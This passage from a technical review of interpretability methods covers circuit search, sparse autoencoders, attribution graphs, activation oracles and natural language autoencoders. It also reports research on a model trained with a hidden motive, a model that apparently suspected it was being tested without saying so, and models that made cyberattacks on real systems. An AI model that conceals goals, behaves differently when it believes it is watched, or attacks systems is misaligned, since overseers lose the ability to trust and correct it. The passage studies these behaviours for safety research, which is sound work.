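$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ without } S - \text{effect of removing } u \text{ with } S \text{ present},$$

where the effect is the size of the change in the model's output probabilities. A dormant backup has a small effect at first and a large one later. An irrelevant head has a small effect both times, and a head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero. If one picks a known backup and another head at random, this ranking puts the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. As a control, they replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads that did similar damage, and the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. So the procedure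 reacts to which heads are missing, not just to a damaged model. It needs only about two tests per head, but someone has to find the first set $S$ by other means.

The label "backup" also covers more than one kind of head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the eight, which behave much like name movers, contribute about as much whether the name movers are present or not. Others contribute more once the name movers are disabled. The effect of head 10.2, for example, rises from 0.05 to 0.31. Some of the compensation comes from head 10.7, which pushes against the right answer in the intact model but slightly supports it when the name movers are gone. Gong and colleagues disabled heads with zeros, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used values from unrelated names, so their results for individual heads needn't agree.

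*Slaying the Hydra* offers two remedies that don't require a known set. One is to hold components downstream of the patched heads at their original values, so that they can't compensate. In the name task, patching the backups as a group appeared to do more damage than patching the name movers (0.74 versus 0.14). When Vaidyanathan and colleagues held other heads fixed in this way, patching the name movers did more damage (1.16 versus 0.60).

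The other remedy is to search over sets of heads. A program called JuntaLearner gives each head a score that determines how likely it is to be drawn. At each step it draws several sets, patches all the heads in each set at once, and raises the scores of heads in sets that do a lot of damage when patched. The sets start large and gradually shrink. A large set often contains both members of a redundant pair, so patching it reveals their joint effect. Smaller sets later help separate useful heads from those that happened to be drawn with them. Starting with large sets worked better than training on single heads throughout on all three models in the main experiments. Holding downstream heads fixed during the search made the results worse on GPT-2 and Llama, and on the third model it helped on one measure and hurt on two.

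### Comparing the methods

Comparing search methods ideally requires knowing the correct circuit, but *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that no established method yields a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. It therefore uses networks built to contain a known circuit, starting from short programs that a compiler called Tracr translates into transformer weights. These networks may be too easy a test. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 compiled programs from a benchmark of this kind and found practically no interaction between the patched component and the rest of the network in 99 of them. A method could therefore do well on that benchmark and still fail on backup heads.

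The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), from 2025, uses ordinary language models instead and scores circuits by what they do. It covers 12 combinations of a model and a task, with GPT-2 small as the smallest model and Llama-3.1-8B as the largest. A method ranks the components or edges. The benchmark builds circuits $C_k$ from the top-ranked share $k$, sets everything else to counterfactual values, and computes the faithfulness

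$$F(k) = \frac{M(C_k) - M(\text{empty circuit})}{M(\text{full model}) - M(\text{empty circuit})}.$$

It then combines the results for different sizes in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - F(k)|\, dk.$$

A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0.

In September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution, a learned-mask method from Arora and colleagues, led on CPR with an average of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method replaces the size penalty with a random circuit size, picked at every training step, and makes the masks add up to that size. A single training run therefore ranks all the edges.

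But an average of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer more than five times as strongly as the full model does, which is a strange thing to reward if the aim is to explain the model. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR for letting such excesses cancel out failures at other sizes, and for giving large circuits so much weight that even a random ranking earns about 0.25. In October, *Slaying the Hydra* compared their published circuits with JuntaLearner's on MIB's public test data. On $1 - \text{CMD}$, which penalises overshooting, JuntaLearner's total over the 12 combinations was 9.1 and Matryoshka Attribution's was 1.0. Matryoshka Attribution was still better at recovering the behaviour with very small circuits. Neither method is best overall, so a leaderboard position is hard to interpret without knowing the metric.

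Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ran the methods on five tasks in each of three models. They scored three properties of the top-ranked heads, giving extra weight to small circuits. The best possible score is 1.

| Ranking method | Damage when removed | Behaviour kept when alone | Damage, minus damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of single heads | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
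| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The team chose JuntaLearner's settings for each model by its scores on these same tasks, so its tiny lead over exact patching is little evidence that it is the better method. Exact patching's strong performance is more surprising, because it is known to miss redundant heads. Perhaps those heads matter less on most tasks than on the name task, or perhaps the other methods miss them too. The last column is useful for anyone who intends to disable a behaviour, since disabling heads that many tasks share can do a lot of damage without being specific to that behaviour.

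All but one of the rows rank heads by signed effect, with heads that oppose the right answer at the bottom. Ranking by absolute size puts helpful and harmful heads together, and exact patching then drops from 0.64 to 0.56 in the first column. (Matryoshka Attribution learns its ranking directly.)

### Different prompts, different circuits

A search finds a circuit for a particular set of prompts. Méloux and colleagues measured how much the circuit changes when the prompts change, using EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

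When the team paraphrased the prompts, the average index was 0.80, which for two circuits of 100 edges means about 89 edges in common. When they only resampled the original prompts, drawing a new set of the same size with replacement, it was 0.56, or about 72 edges in common. On average, then, resampling changed the circuits more than paraphrasing did, although later papers often cite this work as evidence that paraphrasing changes circuits dramatically. The two averages are not quite comparable, because the team didn't paraphrase the prompts for one of the three tasks.

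Some of the instability arises before any search algorithm selects edges. With exact patching in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size, and with EAP's estimates the variation was often larger than the average. If many edges have similar scores, a small change in the prompts is enough to move some across the cut-off.

The method's settings also affect which circuit it finds. On the name task in one Llama model, two variants of the search had almost no edges in common with the most typical circuit. This disagreement is less worrying than it would be between circuits that work, because these circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model on about 70% of prompts or more. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides a fairer comparison, using the top 200 edges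 from two attribution methods in models with 7 and 12 billion parameters. The average Jaccard index was 0.42, compared with the 0.06 or less expected by chance.

Wu and colleagues found a much stronger effect of wording when they looked for a separate circuit for each sentence. In GPT-2 small, on a subject-verb agreement task, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped heavily, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because a task can be phrased in unlimited ways.

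That conclusion is too strong if different edges can carry out the same mechanism, as Makou and colleagues found when they tested edges from one condition on another. Even so, pooling many templates and reporting the average circuit is risky, because the average may describe none of them. It is better to run the search on each template separately, test each circuit on the other templates, and pool only the circuits that transfer. Méloux and colleagues suggest resampling at least 100 times and tentatively requiring an average Jaccard index of at least 0.8 before calling a circuit stable.

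### Provable and certified circuits

Two papers from 2026 replace some of this checking with guarantees. Hadad and colleagues guarantee that a circuit's output stays within a chosen distance of the full network's for every input in a continuous region, such as all slightly altered versions of an image. They join the network to a copy of the circuit and give the combined network to a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's outputs. A related guarantee covers every value the removed components could take over such a region, so the result no longer depends on one choice of counterfactual.

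The experiments used small image classifiers for tasks such as recognising handwritten digits and traffic signs. Circuits from an ordinary search, which checks only sampled inputs, met the first guarantee in 10% to 47% of cases. Circuits from the provable search always met it, but they were slightly larger and took 3 to 50 minutes to find, compared with less than a second for the ordinary search. Current verifiers can't handle large language models.

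Their theory also explains when greedy removal can be trusted. If adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, greedy removal ends with a circuit that would break if any group of components were removed. Guarantees over suitably broad regions meet this condition, but ordinary tests of faithfulness don't, since the heads outside the circuit in the name task can help or hurt depending on what else is present. Even when the condition holds, greedy removal would keep only one of two interchangeable heads. To help find the other, Hadad and colleagues offer the blocking set, a group of components whose removal breaks every possible circuit. Two interchangeable heads form a blocking set only when taken together.

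Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the dependence on prompts. They run an existing search on 1,000 random subsets of the prompts and count how often it selects each edge. An edge goes into the certified circuit only if it is selected in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, with a margin for sampling error. If the search discards each prompt with probability $p$, the result holds for any

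$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements of prompts, with 99.9% confidence. For $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the formula gives $r = 1$. Discarding more prompts gives a larger $r$, up to 59 in their experiments, but leaves the search with less data.

The largest language model tested was GPT-2 small. On the same kind of prompts, the certified circuits needed 58% fewer edges than EAP-IG's circuits on the name task and 75% fewer on Greater-Than, without any loss of accuracy. The certified circuit for the name task still contains about 13% of the model's edges, or roughly 4,000, far too many for a person to interpret one by one.

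The certificate covers small changes to a particular set of prompts, but not a new template that replaces all of them. It also doesn't show that the circuit is faithful. If a search picks one of two interchangeable heads in half of the runs and the other in the rest, neither reaches the threshold, and the certified circuit omits both. A researcher should look at the edges that narrowly missed the threshold and test whether removing some of them together breaks the behaviour.

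## Getting candidate explanations from learned features and readouts in words

A circuit search doesn't explain what the parts it returns do. Wang and colleagues had to think of a role for each head themselves, which works only if the right idea occurs to someone. Several newer tools generate candidate explanations from the network's activations, either by learning a dictionary of features or by translating activations into sentences. They sometimes produce explanations nobody had considered, but also many wrong ones.

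### How a sparse autoencoder builds its dictionary

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation $x$, a list of $D$ numbers, and rewrites it as a list $z$ of $M$ numbers, nearly all of them zero. $M$ is usually larger than $D$. It then tries to rebuild $x$ from $z$. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a common version:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

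TopK keeps the $K$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU does the same to any negative ones. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimise the squared error $\|\hat{x} - x\|_2^2$. Another version drops TopK and instead penalises the total activity in $z$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat{x} - x\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

A larger $\lambda$ produces more zeros. In both versions, each entry of $z$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction.

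The training loss doesn't refer to meaning, but researchers hope that features will match concepts anyway, because a large collection of texts covers a huge number of concepts while any one sentence involves only a few. They often do. For example, a dictionary trained on speeches in Congress had one feature for criticism of Congress for inaction and another for people named Katie or Kathryn.

### From a dictionary to a hypothesis

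Suppose a researcher wants to know what makes a model refuse some harmless requests. A dictionary can suggest answers in four steps:

1. Run the model on many requests, and record each feature's activity and whether the model refused.
2. Rank the features by how well their activity predicts refusal.
3. Show a language model the texts that activate a top-ranked feature most strongly, along with texts that don't activate it, and ask what sets the first group apart. The answer becomes the feature's name.
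4. Have a language model mark new requests for the named concept. Check that the marks agree with the feature's activity and that they predict refusal.

The fourth step is necessary because the second step searches so many features. If a dictionary has 10,000 features and none is related to refusal, about 500 will still pass a test at the 5% level.

Feature names are also wrong more often than one might expect. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a feature that responds when a model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. From the example texts, they had thought it represented sums ending in 5. They could correct the mistake because they could plot the feature over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can make such a plot for refusals, and the team expects its labels there to be worse.

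Movva and colleagues (2025) built the best-known program of this kind, HypotheSAEs. It takes a collection of texts and a target, such as how many readers clicked on each headline. It trains a sparse autoencoder on embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise whole texts, and selects the features that best predict the target using a statistical model such as the lasso, a regression that sets most of its coefficients to zero. A language model then turns each selected feature into a hypothesis of the form "headlines that contain this concept get more clicks". The selection step can use any statistical model, so a researcher can also control for known influences on the target, as *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) proposes.

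According to Peng and colleagues, HypotheSAEs produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly, topic models, counts of short phrases, or selecting straight from the embeddings. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful. (Movva is an author of both papers, so this isn't an outside assessment.)

These results are about headlines and readers. They don't explain how any network works, since the embeddings are used only as a convenient description of the text. To study a network, a researcher has to replace the embeddings with the network's own activations and the clicks with its own behaviour, as in the refusal example. Even then, the four steps establish only a correlation. Refusals might correlate with a feature for medical vocabulary because the model reacts to something else that medical questions share, and only an intervention on the feature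 can rule that out.

### Known and unknown concepts

Sparse autoencoders have done badly in large comparisons with simpler methods. Peng and colleagues describe one in which classifiers answered 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on an autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers trained on the model's raw activations. In another comparison, with 500 concepts, four simpler methods were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting a concept, and prompting and fine-tuning were better at making a model mention it.

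Peng and colleagues argue that these failures share a cause, which is that the researcher already knew the concept and wanted to do something with it. The features are computed from the activations, so they can't contain more information about a known concept than the activations do. But someone who asks which concepts predict clicks doesn't have a concept yet, so a readable list of candidates is very useful. Unreliable features also do less harm here, because once a feature has suggested a concept, the researcher can label the texts for that concept directly and stop using the feature.

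The argument explains the negative results well. I trust it less as a prediction of where autoencoders will succeed, because they have also failed on a discovery task.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to find a model's hidden motive. Giving the agent access to a sparse autoencoder they had trained on general text didn't reliably help. The autoencoder had features for some of the model's quirks, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. A sparse autoencoder can only provide features for concepts that came up often enough in its training data.

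Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have picked it out in advance, even if it is a familiar one, such as surprise. Fourier analysis in modular addition would count. A concept with no name in any language is harder, because the third step would give its feature a wrong or vague name. The feature's direction would still be in the dictionary, and a researcher could intervene on it without naming it.

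*FaithfulSAE* (2025) notes that autoencoders trained on the same network from different random starting points often learn different features, so it is worth training more than one. A readable feature also may not reflect anything the network learned, since autoencoders find readable features even in networks with random weights.

### Tracing one prompt through a replacement model

A dictionary lists concepts without showing how one leads to another. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic show these connections with attribution graphs, which trace the features behind a single output. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. One of its prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might first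 work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

The method begins by building a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder does the work of the MLP layers. This is a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and help to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

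Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream, $a^\ell$ the feature activations, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The Haiku transcoder has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token.

The replacement is far from perfect. For a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement's top next-token prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, excluding those that the original predicted incorrectly or with more than 80% confidence. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add "error nodes", which supply whatever the transcoder missed, and fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. These changes force the output to match the original's exactly.

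With attention fixed, each feature's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier parts of the graph. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. A program prunes it to the parts with the most influence on the answer, which typically removes 90% of the nodes and 20% of the behaviour explained. The researchers then read the example texts for the remaining features, name them, and group similar ones by hand.

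In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features that promote saying a capital. The "Texas" and say-a-capital features both feed into features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use both the two-step route and a shortcut. Someone asking whether the model reasons or relies on memory might easily not have listed the possibility that it does both.

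The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it against Haiku itself by suppressing the "Dallas" features. The "Texas" features became less active, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The changed answers are the best evidence, because some of the effects on intermediate features agree with the graph automatically as a result of how the team intervenes.

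Graphs can also show that a favoured explanation is wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Haiku plans some rhymes in advance, although they had expected it to choose a rhyming word only on reaching the end of the line. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

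Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. The published cases come from that quarter. Anyone can try the method on open models with the software from Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), but can expect most graphs to be disappointing.

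Some explanations can't appear in these graphs. Because the method fixes attention, a graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why attention linked those tokens. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph attributes the next word, "Sally", to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the more interesting step of matching the two "Aunts". The method would fail in the same way on the name task, where the S-inhibition heads work by redirecting the attention of later heads.

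The graphs also leave out inactive features, but a model may answer a question only because something has switched off its "can't answer" features. Comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" helped the team find these features. Finally, the graphs don't show what happens inside error nodes. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

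### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on much less data. If a behaviour appears only after fine-tuning, a researcher can set aside every explanation that would apply equally to the earlier model. The simplest way to use this is to run both models on the same $N$ texts and rank the features of a shared dictionary by how much their average activity changed:

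$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( z_i^{\text{after}}(n) - z_i^{\text{before}}(n) \right).$$

If 100 features out of a million change noticeably, a person can read the examples for all of them in a day or two. Both models must process the same texts. If each model processes its own output, many features will differ just because the texts do.

Differences in writing can also be informative if they are what the researcher wants to explain. Peng and colleagues describe a project that compared two sizes of OLMo2 using features of their outputs. The project found that the larger model was better at archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would", a difference most people wouldn't think to test for.

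A shared dictionary trained only on the earlier model may have no feature for a concept that fine-tuning introduced, so the most important change can end up in the reconstruction error. Researchers can reduce this problem by training the dictionary on activations from both models.

An average can also hide a change in timing. Venhoff and Arcuschin's comparison suggested that the base model could already backtrack, and that training it to reason mainly taught it when to do so. A backtracking feature might have nearly the same average activity in both models but be active at quite different moments, so the largest differences on single tokens are worth checking too. Since the comparison removes whatever the two models share, it can't explain how the base model's ability to backtrack works.

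### Asking a model about activations

Features still need names, and reading a graph takes skill. Other tools put activations into words directly. One of the simplest is the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved in October in *Circuits Updates*. A Jacobian is a table of how strongly each earlier number in a computation affects each later one. The lens averages these tables over many token positions and uses the result to turn an intermediate activation into a list of tokens. It takes little compute to run, but a list of tokens can only hint at a proposal like "the user is pretending to be a doctor".

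An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model trained to play Taboo by getting the user to guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle could report both the model's goal and the secret word from the activations alone.

The training builds on a method from Pan and colleagues' *LatentQA*. Researchers give a model an instruction, such as to talk about quantum mechanics, and save activations from the conversation that follows. They know the instruction, so they can write questions with known answers and train the oracle on them. Karvonen and colleagues added yes-or-no classification tasks, and a task in which the oracle predicts the text around an activation. Each addition improved the oracle's answers to unfamiliar kinds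 of question.

Researchers score oracles on questions with known answers, but a correct answer may not show what the model represented. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the nearby text from an activation and then answer from that text. If an oracle correctly reports that a user is angry, the model may have represented the anger, or the oracle may have recovered the user's insults and inferred the anger itself. The Taboo example is more convincing because the secret word never appears in the conversation.

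The wording of a question can also influence an oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles with a basic recipe and found that simple rewording shifted their scores by up to 10%. When they asked one oracle why a model had answered a question about electronic locks as it did, its answer was a made-up story about a memorable brand name. Oracles are useful for narrowing down an existing idea, but they are less likely to produce a new one because someone has to think of the question first.

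### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, also at Anthropic, designed a tool that needs no question. A natural language autoencoder works like a sparse autoencoder, except that the middle stage is a piece of text instead of a list of numbers. One language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of at most about 500 tokens. A second one, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average error

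$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\| h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \|_2^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h),$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

Both start as copies of the model under study, and at first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. The team therefore begins by training it on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The main score is the fraction of variance explained,

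$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\| h - \bar{h} \|_2^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The first stage reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A high score could come from a private code between the two models. To test this, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The descriptions also became better at conveying facts that the activations should contain, though sometimes only slightly, as on one classification test where accuracy rose from 83% to 86%.

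The best example of a new hypothesis concerns an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers came to suspect that someone had translated foreign prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language. It is hard to think of a question for an oracle that would have led them to this hypothesis. When they searched the data, they found examples of this mismatch.

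### Fluent and false descriptions

These descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the passage never mentioned. The rate of such errors stayed roughly flat throughout training, while the reconstruction kept improving.

The verbaliser's explanations can contain false details because it is rewarded for reconstruction, and a false detail can help with that. If a passage is about a dynasty, naming the wrong king of that dynasty still helps the reconstructor work out roughly where the activation lies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims one at a time. On average, reconstruction suffered most when they deleted a true claim, less when they deleted a false but related claim, and least when they deleted an unrelated claim. The differences were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was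 true. Fluency is also little evidence that an explanation is true, since the verbaliser learned its style from another model's guesses before it had any reward for accuracy.

The team trusts broad themes more than details, and gives more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. Both habits come from checking claims about the input text, which is easy to do because the text is available to read. It is unknown whether they work equally well for claims about what the model believes, which are usually the interesting ones. The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it might infer something from an activation that the original model never computed.

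A researcher can test such a claim indirectly by changing something that should change the belief. The descriptions often suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected a test when its written reasoning didn't mention one. When the team rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic, this happened less often or equally often on every test, although several of the differences were within the noise. A researcher can also edit the description. For the rhyme about the carrot, the team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time.

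A description covers one activation at one layer, so it can't set out an algorithm or explain how representations combine across layers. The choice of layer also matters a great deal. In the model with the hidden motive, descriptions from an autoencoder trained just before the middle layer mentioned the motive, but those from one trained two-thirds of the way through didn't. The model may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour. Each token of text produces about 500 tokens of description, so reading every position is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

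### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic, which developed both attribution graphs and natural language autoencoders, has changed its priorities for interpretability research. Its interpretability team spent years trying to explain models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It will also study how models think at other levels of abstraction.

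One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so reading its output reveals less about how it reached an answer. He argues that this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Another is that models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating, including cyberattacks on real systems, and investigators want to know what a model was thinking when it acted.

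The change reflects a judgement about what will be useful soon, and people who need to catch a misbehaving model this year may well agree with it. Someone who wants to know which algorithm a network runs has more reason to combine readouts in words with attribution graphs. For example, a readout might suggest that the model represents a particular rhyme, and the researcher can then use an attribution graph to form hypotheses about which earlier features produced that representation and which later ones use it.

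## Testing a proposed algorithm against the network's internals

Attribution graphs and readouts in words start from the network and lead to an idea about its algorithm. A researcher who already has an idea can work in the opposite direction, writing the algorithm down and then looking for it inside the network. Méloux and colleagues call this approach "what-then-where". Its main advantage is that a written algorithm gives exact predictions. If the algorithm has an intermediate step, the researcher can calculate what the final answer would be if that step gave a different result, then check whether the network behaves the same way.

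### Causal abstraction

The theory behind these checks is causal abstraction, which defines when a small algorithm is an accurate simplification of a large network. An algorithm here is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones. To compare it with a network, a researcher needs an alignment, which assigns each variable to a part of the network and supplies a function $\tau$ that translates the activations there into values of the variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state the condition as

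$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}(\tau(x)).$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, and $I \leftarrow i$ is an intervention that sets some activations $I$ to the values $i$. For every input and every intervention, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm.

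Researchers can't try every intervention on a real network, so they use interchange interventions. They pick two inputs, a base and a source, and run the algorithm on the base with one variable set to its value on the source. They then do the same with the matching part of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer after these interventions.

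### A calculation by hand

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes "and", using two hidden neurons. For inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1,

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \quad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2, \quad O = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8.$$

The answer is "true" if $O$ is above zero, which happens only for the input (1, 1), where $O$ is 0.08.

Take an algorithm with one intermediate variable: store the first input as $V$, then answer "true" if $V$ and the second input are both 1. Suppose that the neuron $h_1$ plays the part of $V$. With four possible inputs there are 16 pairs of base and source. For the base (0, 1), $h_2$ stays at 0.94 and $h_1$ comes from the source:

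| Source | $h_1$ from the source | $O$ | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.86 | false | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | −1.20 | false | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.08 | true | true |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | −0.26 | false | true |

The last row is a mismatch. The other 12 pairs all agree, so the IIA is 15/16, or 94%. An IIA means little without a baseline. Here the baseline is 75%, because a swap that had no effect on the network would still agree with the algorithm on the 12 of 16 pairs where the algorithm predicts no change.

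The mismatch arises because $h_1$ mixes the two inputs. The combination $y_1 = 0.94h_1 + 0.34h_2$ always equals $x_1$, and $y_2 = -0.34h_1 + 0.94h_2$ always equals $x_2$. Converting the $h$ values to $y$ values rotates the plane by 20 degrees. If one takes $y_1$ from the source, keeps $y_2$ from the base and converts back to $h_1$ and $h_2$, all 16 pairs agree. The network does contain the algorithm's variable, but along a direction that combines both neurons.

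### Letting gradient descent find the rotation

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it. Let $R$ be a rotation of a layer's activations $h$, and let $P$ keep the few rotated coordinates that stand for the variable and set the others to zero. The patched activation is

$$h' = R^{-1}\big(P R\, h_{\text{source}} + (1 - P) R\, h_{\text{base}}\big).$$

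The search starts from a random $R$. It computes the network's answer with $h'$ in place, measures how far that answer is from the algorithm's answer after the same swap, and adjusts $R$ by gradient descent to shrink the difference. The network and the algorithm stay fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis, with some coordinates left over for activity that has no counterpart in the algorithm.

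Geiger and colleagues tested distributed alignment search (DAS) on small networks that had learned to tell whether two pairs of objects are alike in that both match or both differ. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In the first hidden layer, DAS found an alignment with this algorithm that had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.00, while the best alignment with whole neurons scored 0.73. A rival algorithm, which stores only the identity of the first object, scored about 0.50.

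A subspace can get a perfect score and still be mislabeled. In another experiment, a language model judged whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for "the first word implies the second". But when Geiger and colleagues searched inside that subspace, they found it could be split almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. The model had stored the two words there, but not yet the relation between them. The same check on the matching pairs found no such split, so those networks did seem to represent sameness.

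### Four algorithms for a price range

The best-known use of the method on a larger model is by Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*. They studied Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and told it to say yes only if a price lay between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. It was right 85% of the time. They wrote four algorithms by hand, all of which solve the task perfectly:

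- **Left boundary:** check whether the price is above the lower limit, and do everything else in the last step.
- **Left and right boundary:** check each limit separately, and say yes if the price passes both checks.
- **Mid-point distance:** find the middle of the range, and compare the price's distance from it with half the range's width.
- **Bracket identity:** carry both limits forward as a single interval, and compare the price with it in the last step.

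Their version of DAS also learns how many coordinates each variable needs. They ran it on seven layers and many token positions, and these are the best scores:

| Algorithm | Best IIA | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

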